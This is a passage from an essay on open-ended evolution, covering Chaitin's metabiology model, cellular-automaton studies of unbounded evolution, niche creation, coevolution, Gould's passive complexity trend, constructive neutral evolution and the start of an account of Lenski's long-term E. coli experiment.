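Reducing uncertainty comes closer than England's result to giving evolution a goal, but it doesn't rank organisms. Any organism must find its world predictable enough to survive in, which is a minimal criterion that bacteria have met for billions of years without evolving bodies like ours. Reducing uncertainty would be an objective only if organisms that faced less of it always outcompeted those that faced more, and Fields and Levin don't show that. The amount of uncertainty an organism faces also changes as its rivals and predators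 evolve, because they make up much of what it has to predict.

The evidence is also thin. Embryologists have watched development many times, but there is only one history of life to study, as Fields and Levin acknowledge. If they are right, they have described where lineages tend to end up, much as a geographer might observe that most rivers reach the sea. Taken literally, their comparison of evolution to embryonic development would also imply an end to large-scale novelty, because an embryo stops changing its form once it reaches the target. They don't draw that conclusion but describe evolution as a sequence of transitions to ever larger organisations.

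### How many proteins there could be

Physics limits what can evolve, since the Earth contains a finite number of atoms. Whether this limit matters in practice depends on how many of the possibilities life has already used up. Proteins make a good test because their possible sequences are easy to count. A protein is a chain of amino acids, nearly always of 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰.

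Even an absurdly high estimate shows that life can have produced very few of the possible sequences of 100 amino acids. Suppose the whole mass of the Earth consisted of dried bacteria, and a new set replaced them every 20 minutes for four billion years. At 0.3 trillionths of a gram each, England's figure for *E. coli*, there would be about 2 × 10⁴⁰ bacteria at a time, and about 2 × 10⁵⁴ over some 10¹⁴ generations. The 1.6 billion bonds in each cell are enough for 16 million chains of 100 amino acids. If no chain ever repeated another, the bacteria would have produced about 3 × 10⁶¹ sequences, which is less than one in 10⁶⁸ of those possible.

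The universe is too small and too young to have made every possible protein of 200 amino acids, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012). Even if all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe made such proteins at the pace of the Planck time, which is less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds, 10³⁹ times the lifetime of the universe would not be long enough to make them all. They infer that history matters in biology in a way that it doesn't for a gas, whose particles physicists can treat as eventually passing through every available arrangement. Most complex things will never exist, so explaining why hearts do exist requires an account of the ancestors in which they evolved.

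These figures all count sequences, but a new sequence doesn't necessarily do anything new. Replacing one amino acid often leaves a protein doing the same job, and many random chains do nothing useful. The number of different jobs that proteins can do might be far smaller than 10¹³⁰, and nobody knows how to count possible ways of life. The arithmetic shows that life will not run out of molecules to try, but not that the untried ones would make new niches possible.

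### Why finite systems repeat

A system with a finite number of possible states must eventually repeat itself if a fixed rule determines each state from the one before and nothing outside interferes. For example, a row of three lamps, each on or off, has only eight possible patterns. If a fixed rule determines which pattern follows each one, the row must return to an earlier pattern within eight steps. The rule then produces the same next pattern as before, so the row repeats the same loop for ever.

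A row of w lamps has 2ʷ patterns, so it must repeat one within 2ʷ steps. This limit is the row's Poincaré recurrence time. For 300 lamps it is about 10⁹⁰ steps, which at a billion steps a second would take more than 10⁶³ times the age of the universe.

Since every finite isolated system has such a limit, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, look for open-endedness in part of a system. They divide the system into an "organism" and an "environment" and define two properties:

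- The organism shows unbounded evolution if its sequence of states, or of rules, goes on without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size.
- It shows innovation if no isolated system of the same size could produce its sequence of states under any single fixed rule.

An organism with both properties counts as open-ended. To see how often this happens, the study used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 256 possible rules.

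The rule normally stays the same throughout a run, but Adams and colleagues compared three ways of letting the organism's rule change. In the self-dependent version, the program flips the rule's entry for each triplet that is at least as frequent in the organism as in the environment. In the externally driven version, the values of the environment's eight cells become the organism's next rule. In the random version, noise flips the entries. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that counted as open-ended.

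| Cells in organism | Fixed rule | Self-dependent, environment of equal width | Self-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

The externally driven version does best for very small organisms, but its success rate falls sharply as the organism grows, as does the random version's. Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs in either version with eight cells. The self-dependent version's success rate declines less if the environment is large enough. When the environment was half as wide as the organism, this version produced no open-ended runs at any organism width. But these systems are tiny, and a trend over five widths is weak evidence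 for a universal mechanism.

In the self-dependent version, the organism's rule changes, but the procedure for changing it is fixed. The model therefore still has a fixed law, although Adams and colleagues describe changing rules as a radical departure from the fixed laws of physics. Together, the organism, its current rule and the environment form a deterministic system. If both rows have seven cells, this system has 2⁷ × 2⁸ × 2⁷ states, or about four million, and must repeat within that many steps. The organism can still exceed the 128-step limit it would have in isolation, because the environment keeps disturbing it. In a living cell, too, the laws of chemistry stay the same, but the genes it switches on depend on the proteins it has already made.

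In these runs the novelty lies in the order of the patterns, which the organism keeps varying. A row of seven cells has 128 possible patterns whatever drives it, so no pattern can be new once all of them have appeared.

A limit that is far enough away may make no practical difference. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that any real biosphere is finite, but call evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales because they see no clear sign of saturation. The fossil record may or may not support them.

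### Possibilities that nobody can list

The piano comparison assumes that evolution has a fixed keyboard. López-Díaz and colleagues admit that their measure of open-endedness, as they apply it, has this limitation because they choose the variables in advance. It can't register an event that changes which variables matter. Packard and colleagues report that Rasmussen and Sibani similarly distinguish optimisation from expansion. A machine-learning program explores a space of fixed size, whereas evolution makes the space larger.

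Longo and colleagues argue against any law of evolution. Physicists begin by choosing the variables that describe a system, such as the positions and momenta of the planets. These variables define a space of possible states, and the equations describe paths through it. Longo and colleagues argue that in biology the relevant variables are functions such as hearing or floating, and that evolution keeps adding new ones nobody could have named beforehand.

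Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish hover at a given depth. On their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that could evolve into an organ for floating. The bladder in turn created a niche, since a bacterium or a worm might evolve to live only there. Selection favoured the bladder for floating, not for housing worms. The bladder would make the worm possible without causing it to evolve, a relation they call enablement. They also argue that nobody could list every new use that evolution might find for parts of the human body over the next three million years, because nobody can list all the environments to come or tell when the list is complete. They conclude that no law entails the evolution of the biosphere.

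That conclusion goes further than the example supports. Anyone can write a short program that would list all 20¹⁰⁰ proteins, given enough time, and a physicist could say much the same about arrangements of atoms in a fish. Nobody can list the uses of those arrangements, but this may reflect the limits of our vocabulary, not a gap in the laws. Unpredictability doesn't prove such a gap either. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that Newton's laws fully determine the paths of a sun and two planets, yet nobody can predict them. They would answer that an astronomer at least knows which variables to follow, whereas nobody could have followed swim bladders before they existed. A reductionist would say that following the atoms was enough. The swim bladder example can't settle this dispute, which is partly about what an explanation of evolution should contain.

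Physical law doesn't provide a fixed set of niches that organisms fill until none are left, and this weaker point is enough to answer the critic. For example, no organism could live inside a swim bladder until fish evolved them. This doesn't make the supply of niches endless, however, because a process can keep producing surprises and still come to an end.

### Endless goals

The claim that any fixed goal must run out is true of goals with a best possible score. A robot at the exit of a maze can't get any closer to it. Other goals have no best score. A program that earns points for writing a longer string of ones can always add another, so it can keep improving forever without doing anything new. Packard and colleagues describe a model by Hintze with a similar weakness. It produces new entities endlessly, but they are all statistically very similar.

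Endless progress is therefore easy to arrange. It is much harder to find one fixed goal that keeps requiring new ideas. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, thinks that naming large numbers is such a goal. In *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (2010), Chaitin sets out a model of evolving software as part of a project that he calls metabiology. It works as follows:

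1. An organism is a computer program that takes no input, outputs a whole number and stops. The number is its fitness.
2. A mutation is also a program. It takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one. Mutations come at random, and a mutation n bits long has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so short ones are more common.
3. If the new organism names a larger number than the old one, it takes the old one's place. Otherwise the old one stays.

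The model has only one organism at a time, and a larger number always ranks higher. This ranking is an objective in the strict sense, and natural selection has no such objective.

Naming a large number in a short space takes ingenuity. With three digits, most people would write 999, but someone who knows about powers can write 9 to the power of 9⁹, which has hundreds of millions of digits. Someone who invents a notation for towers of powers can name much larger numbers. Chaitin measures progress with the Busy Beaver function, BB(N), the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no single method of naming large numbers can match its growth.

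Chaitin then estimates how many mutations it takes to reach BB(N) in three cases. Exhaustive search does not use earlier progress, cumulative evolution builds on it with random mutations, and in directed design he chooses the mutations himself. The figures below leave out constants and, for cumulative evolution, a factor that grows slowly with N.

| | Growth | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
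| Exhaustive search | 2ᴺ | about a million | about 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative evolution | N² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Directed design | N | 20 | 100 |

Exhaustive search must find a whole N-bit champion at once, and the chance of doing so is about one in 2ᴺ. The other two rates depend on the model's ability to store partial success.

### How random mutations add up

Chaitin's proof stores this success in an estimate of Ω, the probability that a program eventually stops if coin tosses determine its bits. Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could find out which programs of up to N bits stop. They would run all programs side by side and add 1/2ⁿ to a running total whenever a program of n bits stopped. Once the total matched the known digits, any program of up to N bits that was still running would never stop, because stopping would push the total above Ω. They could then find the largest number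 output by the programs of up to N bits that had stopped, so knowing N digits of Ω is about as good as knowing BB(N).

The organisms in the proof each contain an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low. Each one runs programs until the total reaches its estimate, then outputs the number of programs that have stopped. A better estimate takes longer to reach and so gives a larger number. The useful mutations, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, raise the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose, to simplify, that Ω were about 0.7 and the first estimate were 0:

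- M₁ raises the estimate to 0.5. This is below 0.7, so the new organism stops, names a larger number and replaces the old one.
- M₂ would raise it to 0.75. The running total never gets that high, so the new organism never stops, and the old one stays.
- M₃ raises it to 0.625, which succeeds.
- M₄ raises it to 0.6875, which also succeeds.

Each attempt settles one more binary digit of Ω, whether it succeeds or fails, much as each question halves the range in a guessing game. In directed design, Chaitin tries the mutations in order, so N attempts are enough. With random mutations, the organism has to wait for M₁, then for M₂, and so on up to the Nth. The wait for Mₖ grows only slightly faster than k, because specifying the mutation takes little more information than specifying k. The N waits add up to roughly N². Mutations that arrive in the wrong order do no harm, because the organism keeps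 the progress it has made.

### The oracle

No computer could run this model as Chaitin describes it, because the model has to reject organisms that would run for ever and skip mutations that would never finish. That requires solving the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given program will eventually stop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every possible program. Chaitin therefore assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the answers. He thinks it fair for a proof to exploit the oracle when comparing organisms, but questionable to exploit it for mutations.

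The oracle keeps the model running and also supplies its new information. Random mutations determine which questions are put to the oracle. Chaitin notes that each answer yields only one bit of creativity, and that the organism's inspiration ultimately comes from the oracle. On Earth the environment fills the oracle's role, but the questions it settles are far easier. A mouse's fate in winter shows only whether it can survive that winter, which is much less than knowing whether a program will run forever. Chaitin's growth rates are therefore no guide to the speed of biological evolution.

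*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that Abrahão later proved a similar result for a more realistic model, in which programs have limited resources and gain N bits of complexity in about N²(log N)² mutations. Complexity here means complexity under a time limit, a more modest quantity than the original Busy Beaver numbers.

Other researchers treat the impossibility as a merit. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) reports that Chaitin's model meets a formal definition of open-ended evolution that no decidable system with computable dynamics can meet. Roughly, the definition excludes any system whose behavior a computer could work out. This rules out every ordinary computer program, so the definition is little help in choosing between two programs. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended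 Evolution and Emergence* (2016) concedes that the model "might also seem unnatural at first glance".

### New digits and new structure

Chaitin calls this progress creativity, but the organisms in his proof all consist of the same code followed by an estimate of Ω, and only the estimate evolves. He accepts that he can't show that more elaborate structure must appear in this model. He also observes that random mutation will produce long runs of organisms that each just output a number one higher than the previous organism's. The goal rewards these steps too, although they are no more inventive than adding ones to a string.

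Chaitin therefore built a second model in a simpler programming language, where structure is easier to see. Its organisms are programs that calculate functions, and a faster-growing function is fitter. A program with a single loop can double a number, a loop inside a loop can calculate powers of 2, and a third level gives towers of powers. Any fixed number of levels limits how fast a function can grow, and Chaitin proves that the number of levels will increase without limit. But the proof relies on a single mutation, which counts the levels in the current program and substitutes a standard program with one more. The hierarchy therefore gets deeper forever by adding the same kind of level each time.

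Even so, the first model refutes the claim that a fixed goal must bring progress to an end. It needs a goal with no best score, a judge that can always tell which organism is better, and unlimited room for programs to grow. A real computer's finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so progress would stop once evolution found the one that outputs the largest number. The model's progress is novel in the sense that each new digit of Ω is a real discovery, unlike another 1 added to the end of a string, because the digits never run out and any one program can generate only a limited number of them. But the goal doesn't require new kinds of organism, so the progress need not be novel in that sense.

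The difficulty in Chaitin's model also comes from mathematics, which always contains a larger number that is harder to name. Reproduction is not difficult in this way. A bacterium that divides in warm broth has already reproduced, and no law of physics makes reproduction harder for its descendants. If reproduction has kept requiring new solutions, the reason must lie in the organisms' surroundings, including other organisms.

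## How new forms arise while the requirement to reproduce stays the same

All organisms have to leave descendants, but what they need to do so depends largely on the organisms around them, which may eat them, infect them, shade them, feed them or give them somewhere to live. As these neighbours evolve, a species may have to solve new problems to keep reproducing, or new ways of life may become possible for it. Other new forms arise without such pressure, and biologists disagree about how much of life's complexity was ever favoured by selection.

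### How oxygen created niches

Adding oxygen to the air is probably the largest change organisms have made to their surroundings. Early microbes that lived on sunlight needed hydrogen to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. They took it from substances like hydrogen sulphide, which is plentiful only in a few places, such as volcanic springs. The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a way to take it from water instead. Splitting water also produces oxygen, which the cells released as waste. For a long time dissolved iron and volcanic gases reacted with the oxygen and removed it, but around 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air.

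Oxygen damages cells that have no chemical defences against it, so many microbes could survive only where it didn't reach, such as in deep mud. Others used it to get more energy from their food. A cell that ferments a molecule of glucose gets two molecules of ATP, the substance that powers most of its work, while a cell that burns the glucose with oxygen gets about 30. With that much energy available, organisms could live by chasing and eating one another, and large animals in turn became food and habitat for parasites and gut bacteria.

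Selection favoured splitting water because it let cells grow almost anywhere with light. The oxygen this released made animals possible as a side effect. The oldest widely accepted animal fossils are more than 1.5 billion years younger than the first build-up of oxygen, perhaps partly because oxygen stayed scarce for much of that time. In Longo and colleagues' sense, oxygen enabled animals but did not cause them to evolve.

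The artificial life researcher Tim Taylor argues in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) that evolution continues only if the adaptive landscape keeps changing, and that organisms change it for one another both directly and by altering their environment. An enzyme that neutralised oxygen was worth little to most cells until oxygen built up, after which few cells in the open could reproduce without one.

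### The Red Queen

Predators, prey and parasites evolve in response to one another, unlike nonliving parts of the environment such as oxygen. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that within many groups of fossils, the risk of extinction did not depend on how long a lineage had already lasted. If lineages steadily got better at surviving, the older ones should have been safer. Van Valen proposed that their competitors and enemies were improving too, so each species had to keep evolving just to survive as well as before. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

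Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* describes how new forms arise when organisms compete for a limited resource. Success depends on being better than the others at getting it. When one type improves, it changes the environment of the rest, and their adaptations change its environment in turn. This process can continue without any outside change.

In this case, selection can favour a trait because it is new. Taylor's 2015 paper cites an experiment that Justin Meyer and colleagues published in 2012 on lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*. The virus normally enters the cell through one particular surface protein. The bacteria evolved to make less of that protein, which made another way in much more useful to the virus. In some of the populations, the virus then evolved to enter through a different protein.

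Van Valen's fossil pattern is weaker evidence for the process than such experiments, because volcanic eruptions or sudden changes of climate could also drive old and young lineages extinct at the same rate. Even a real arms race may produce little that is new. Gazelles and cheetahs can make each other faster without either acquiring a new way of life, and side-blotched lizards can cycle through the same mating strategies indefinitely. Taylor calls only larger changes "creative", such as sensing light or sound for the first time, learning to fly, or forming a new kind of individual. Coevolution can select for such changes only once organisms are able to produce them.

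### Old parts with new uses

Many new abilities begin with a part that already does something else. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for one use, or for none, and later took on another. For example, fossils show that many small dinosaurs had feathers but could not fly, so the feathers probably kept them warm or helped them attract mates. Once some of these animals were gliding or flapping, selection favoured feathers that gave more lift, and eventually the forelimb became a wing.

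Selection favoured feathers at each stage for what they did at the time. A breeding program that scored dinosaurs by how far they could fly would have given the first feathers no credit, just as the closeness score in the maze gave no credit for leaving a dead end. Reproduction rewards anything that leads to more offspring, whether through warmth, display or flight, so it is a much less restrictive requirement than most targets a programmer would write down. It still doesn't reward an intermediate form that is useless or harmful.

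A part with two uses can be a compromise between them, since the best feather for warmth is not the best one for flight. Gene duplication can remove this conflict. Sometimes a cell copies a stretch of DNA twice by mistake, and the offspring inherits a spare copy of a gene. The original can keep working while mutations accumulate in the spare. Most spares stop working, but a few acquire a new use.

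Human colour vision depends on a duplicated gene. Most mammals have a single gene on the X chromosome for a light-sensitive pigment. In an ancestor of apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, this gene duplicated, and the two copies came to make pigments that respond best to slightly different colours. Apes and these monkeys can therefore tell red fruit from green leaves, which most mammals can't. Selection probably favoured the difference between the pigments once it helped the animals find food, but that benefit doesn't explain why the gene was duplicated in the first place.

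A duplicate gene can also become essential without gaining a new function. Suppose a gene is active in both the brain and the liver. After it duplicates, one copy loses the switch that turns it on in the brain, and the other loses the switch for the liver. The animal now needs two genes to do what one did before. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, point out that mutations that damage a function are more common than those that create one. Selection merely permits this division of labour, then prevents the loss of either copy.

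### Individuals that join together

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how things that could once reproduce on their own have repeatedly joined together and afterwards reproduced only as parts of a larger whole. Genes became parts of chromosomes, bacteria became parts of complex cells, cells became parts of animals and plants, and solitary insects became members of colonies.

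The mitochondria in animal and plant cells descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell. The host cell gave them shelter and food, and eventually obtained much of its energy from them. Over many generations, most of the bacteria's genes disappeared or moved into the host's DNA, so mitochondria can no longer live alone. The result was the eukaryotic cell, which makes up all animals, plants and fungi.

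When cells join together, cheats can also exploit the others, as they did among the bacteria that shared an enzyme. In cancer, cells that divide without restraint outgrow their neighbours and harm the body, although a cancer that kills the body normally dies with it. Most animals limit conflict between cells by starting each generation from a single fertilised egg. All the cells in the body then carry nearly the same genes, so a skin cell that leaves no descendants of its own still helps to pass on copies of its genes through the eggs or sperm.

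Snowflake yeast has evolved simple clusters of cells in the laboratory. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, note that such clusters evolve readily in many single-celled lineages, but that the cells may just as readily return to living alone. They consider a lineage whose environment sometimes favours clusters and sometimes single cells. A mutation that helps a cell inside a cluster but handicaps it outside works as a ratchet. Once such mutations accumulate, a cell that leaves the group does badly even when conditions would otherwise favour single cells, so the group has time to evolve further.

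Selection favours joining a group if members leave more descendants than organisms that live alone. It then acts increasingly on the whole group, which can have organs, castes or other features that no single member could. Reproduction is still necessary, but now the group has to reproduce. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, is sceptical about most claimed trends in complexity, but regards it as uncontroversial that life acquired more levels of parts within wholes in this way.

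### A walk that starts at a wall

Gould thought people were too impressed by the rise from bacteria to humans. In his 1996 book *Full House*, he argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so it had far more room to become more complex than simpler. Average complexity would then rise even if complexity gave no general advantage.

A random walk shows how. A walker starts at zero on a numbered line and moves one place up or down at each step, with equal probability, except that at zero the only possible move is up. After n steps, the walker's expected position is about

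√(2n/π)

The expected position is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. It keeps rising even though each step, except from zero, is as likely to go down as up.

Of a thousand independent walkers, the one furthest from zero after 10,000 steps will usually be beyond 300. About 9% will still be at 10 or below, and any stretch of the line near zero will hold more walkers than an equal stretch further out. Gould saw the same pattern in the history of life: bacteria remain the most common organisms, and a few lineages have wandered far from them.

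McShea calls this kind of trend passive. In a driven trend, increases are more common than decreases within most lineages. Even a slight drive matters over a long time. If our walkers had a 51% chance of stepping up, their expected position after 10,000 steps would be more than 200, and only about 0.2% of them would be at 10 or below.

The survival of bacteria suggests that life as a whole has no strong drive towards complexity. Gregory (2008), in *Evolutionary Trends*, considers direct comparisons between ancestors and their descendants a more powerful test, provided that the ancestors are well above the lower limit of complexity. If increases and decreases in complexity are equally common there, the trend is passive. However, biologists can rarely identify a true ancestor in the fossil record, so they have to use approximations.

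Horses show that comparing only the first and last members of a lineage can be misleading. Gregory reports that horses' size changed little during their first 35 million years, after which some lineages became larger while others stayed much the same or shrank. Museums have long displayed a row of ever larger horses, but nobody would have arranged it that way if the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor.

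Selection can still operate in a passive trend, as Gregory stresses. It may create the lower limit on complexity, because organisms that become any simpler die. It may also favour complexity in some lineages and simplicity in others, so that the two roughly balance. A driven trend, in turn, can arise without selection. For example, if an animal starts with a row of identical limbs, almost any change to them makes them more different from one another. The critical essay *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* presents Gould as denying that natural selection produces complexity, but the random-walk explanation doesn't require that claim.

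The definition of complexity also matters. McShea defines it as the number of different kinds of parts or interactions, whether or not they are useful, so a wrecked car counts as complex. Across animals as a whole, he found good evidence of a trend in only one of four types of complexity, and only early in the past 540 million years. Even counts of cell types may mislead, because biologists have studied human cells far more closely than those of most other animals.

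### Complexity that accumulates by accident

The geneticist Michael Lynch makes a case about genes and genomes that is related to Gould's argument about whole lineages. In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, Lynch (2007) objects to biologists' habit of explaining virtually every feature of living things as an adaptation. A slightly harmful mutation can spread by chance, through a process called genetic drift, especially in a small population.

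A standard formula shows how much population size matters. Let N be the number of breeding individuals and s the fraction by which a mutation lowers fitness. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the chance that the mutation will take over, divided by the chance for a harmless mutation, is about

2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

Suppose a useless stretch of DNA lowers fitness by one part in 100,000. In a population of 10,000, it is 90% as likely as a harmless mutation to spread through the whole population. In a population of a million, it is only about one 24-millionth as likely. Small populations can therefore accumulate useless DNA that selection would remove from large ones. This fits the compact genomes and molecular machinery of many bacteria, which usually have much larger populations than animals and plants.

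An organism can also come to depend on clutter that never made it fitter. Arlin Stoltzfus proposed a theory of how this happens, called constructive neutral evolution, in 1999. One of his examples is a group of single-celled organisms that includes the parasite responsible for sleeping sickness. Many of their mitochondrial genes lack some of the letters needed to make a protein. The cell makes an RNA copy of each gene and then inserts or deletes letters, often at dozens of places, before it can use the copy to build what turns out to be an ordinary protein.

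Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues' account of how this arose goes roughly as follows:

1. The cell already has enzymes that happen to be able to edit RNA, though no gene needs editing.
2. A mutation deletes a letter from a gene. This would normally be harmful, but the enzymes can restore the letter in each RNA copy.
3. Since the mutation now does little or no harm, it can spread through the population by chance.
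4. The gene no longer works without editing, so selection removes any later mutation that disables the enzymes.
5. Deletions are more common than insertions, so more places come to need editing.

The process tends to add dependencies rather than remove them. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) explains that removing a dependency requires undoing the particular mutation that created it, whereas a new one can arise almost anywhere in the genome. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022) applies similar reasoning to useless RNA. If the RNA happens to do part of another molecule's job, both can decay until the cell needs each of them. The organism has then gained a working part without any increase in fitness.

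One of the best-tested cases is a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. Most eukaryotes build a ring in this pump from two kinds of protein, but fungi use three. The extra kind arose when a gene was duplicated. The two copies then lost different binding surfaces, so the ring now needs both proteins. When Gregory Finnigan and colleagues put a reconstructed ancestor of these two proteins into modern yeast, they found no sign that the extra protein had given the pump a new function.

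Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues call most other examples speculative, say that the case for RNA editing rests more on logic than on evidence, and acknowledge that the theory still has little mathematics behind it. Comparisons between species can suggest that a complicated part is unnecessary. For example, the ribosome that builds proteins in yeast mitochondria has 73 parts, while its counterpart in trypanosomes, the group that causes sleeping sickness, has 126 and does much the same job. But an advantage can be too small to measure in a laboratory and still matter over thousands of generations.

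### The adaptationist reply

Biologists who give selection a larger role can propose a different order of events in some of these cases. Perhaps mitochondrial genes deteriorated first, and selection then favoured editing because it repaired the damage. Proponents of the neutral account object that the damaged organisms would have competed badly with their relatives for a period. This objection has some force but isn't decisive, because harmful mutations can spread alongside a beneficial one or while temporary conditions hide their effects.

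Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, may have evolved through both neutral and useful steps. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues discuss a reconstruction of its history in which single proteins first formed pairs, and the pairs then joined into groups of four. Pairing may have been neutral, but the groups of four were useful straight away, because once one part has picked up oxygen, the others pick it up more easily. Selection can therefore improve a structure that arose by chance. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that the same may have happened in the ribosome, where proteins that at first only supported its RNA later helped to make it more efficient.

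Measurements of mammals' backbones are also evidence against a purely passive account, at least for that part of the body. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) compared the vertebrae of mammals and their extinct relatives with several mathematical models. Neither a random walk nor a steady push towards complexity fitted the data well. In the models that fitted better, complexity fluctuated around a preferred level and occasionally jumped to a new one. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023), by contrast, describes the changes as directional and sustained.

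The two studies differ on how steady the trend was, but both found a direction that a random walk would not predict. Neither result shows that selection caused the trend. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) explains that models with a shifting preferred level can fit trends with different causes, including differences in how often species split or die out.

Such findings are compatible with Gould's view of life as a whole. Bacteria may have no general tendency to become more complex even if mammals' backbones do, though *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) reports a driven trend within one group of bacteria. *Evolution and Complexity* (Miconi, 2008) concludes that the overall rise in complexity is best understood as passive. Bacteria could also stay simple because simplicity suits their niches, so their abundance doesn't rule out selection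 for complexity elsewhere.

A stronger reply is that Gould's random walk leaves out what the parts do. It can explain why some organisms have many kinds of cell, but not why some of those cells form an eye that focuses light. Most ways of adding parts to an animal would not help it see. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025) argues that biologists' lasting belief in rising complexity concerns "teleonomic" complexity, which serves an organism's apparent goals, such as surviving and reproducing. McShea's definition deliberately excludes this kind of complexity, with good reason, because biologists often don't know what a part is for. His results therefore can't show that teleonomic complexity has failed to increase.

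Knoll and Bambach (2000), in *Directionality in the history of life*, answer Gould with a different measure, the range of ways organisms obtain resources. They accept that forms have spread out from a simple beginning, but argue that part of the expansion was directional. In their account, life passed through major stages, each introducing organisms that obtained resources in new ways. *Competition-driven evolution of organismal complexity* (2019) notes that the maximum size of organisms also rose mainly in two large steps, with the eukaryotic cell and then with multicellular bodies. It takes this as support for a model in which competition drives complexity, but acknowledges that the role of adaptation remains unresolved. Two steps are too few to rule out luck, but they suggest that a few rare inventions mattered more than a long series of small random changes.

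### What has to change for novelty to continue

In the earlier notation, a type X spreads in an environment E when its growth rate ρ(X, E) is positive. Niche creation and coevolution keep changing E, so traits that were once useless can become valuable or even indispensable. Reuse and gene duplication mainly affect which new types can appear. They don't necessarily change what it takes to reproduce, but the traits they produce often do, as eyes and wings did for other animals. When individuals join into a group, both X and E change, because the group becomes a new type of organism and its members have to reproduce through it.

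Passive trends and constructive neutral evolution need no selection for novelty, only variation and either a lower limit or selection against organisms that no longer work. They most clearly support Lehman and Stanley's view of reproduction as a minimal criterion. Two strains that differ by 1% in reproduction compete, but if the difference is small enough for drift to outweigh it, reproduction works almost like a pass-or-fail requirement.

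These processes explain new parts better than new ways of life. A ring with three kinds of protein instead of two is a new structure, but it doesn't let a fungus do anything its ancestors couldn't. Flight, vision and the other usual examples of evolution's creativity required selection for each working improvement, even if some of the raw material had accumulated by chance. Selection could keep producing such improvements under the same requirement to reproduce because that requirement never specified how to reproduce, and other organisms kept changing which methods worked.

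## Bacteria and yeast evolving under fixed laboratory conditions

In a laboratory, researchers can keep a population's environment nearly constant by giving it the same food at the same temperature every day for decades. If novelty depends on a changing environment, such a population should eventually run out of improvements. In one long experiment relevant to this question, bacteria compete for sugar and the researchers don't select among them. In another, the researchers select the yeast that sink fastest, which is an objective in the strict sense.

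### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* founded from one strain. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022, reached 82,000 generations there and has since returned to Michigan with him. That many human generations would take about two million years.

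Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe the daily routine:

1. A researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, which contains a little glucose.
2. The flasks shake at 37 °C for 24 hours. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, then wait.
3. Because only one cell in a hundred moves to the new flask, each population has to grow a hundredfold to recover, which takes about 6.6 doublings.
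4. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The cells survive freezing, so anyone can later revive them and compare them with their descendants.

The researchers transfer whichever cells happen to be in the pipette's drop, without ranking them. But a type that multiplies faster during the day makes up more of the drop, so scarcity makes the bacteria compete here too.

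### Measuring fitness against a fixed rival

Price complained that Fisher's theorem measures fitness against a shifting standard. The freezer supplies a fixed one. To measure a population's fitness, the researchers mix it with a reference strain, such as the revived ancestor, and let the two compete in the usual flask. A genetic marker that makes no difference to growth on glucose gives one competitor red colonies and the other white ones, so the researchers can count both before and after. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates:

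w = ln(A₁/A₀) / ln(B₁/B₀)

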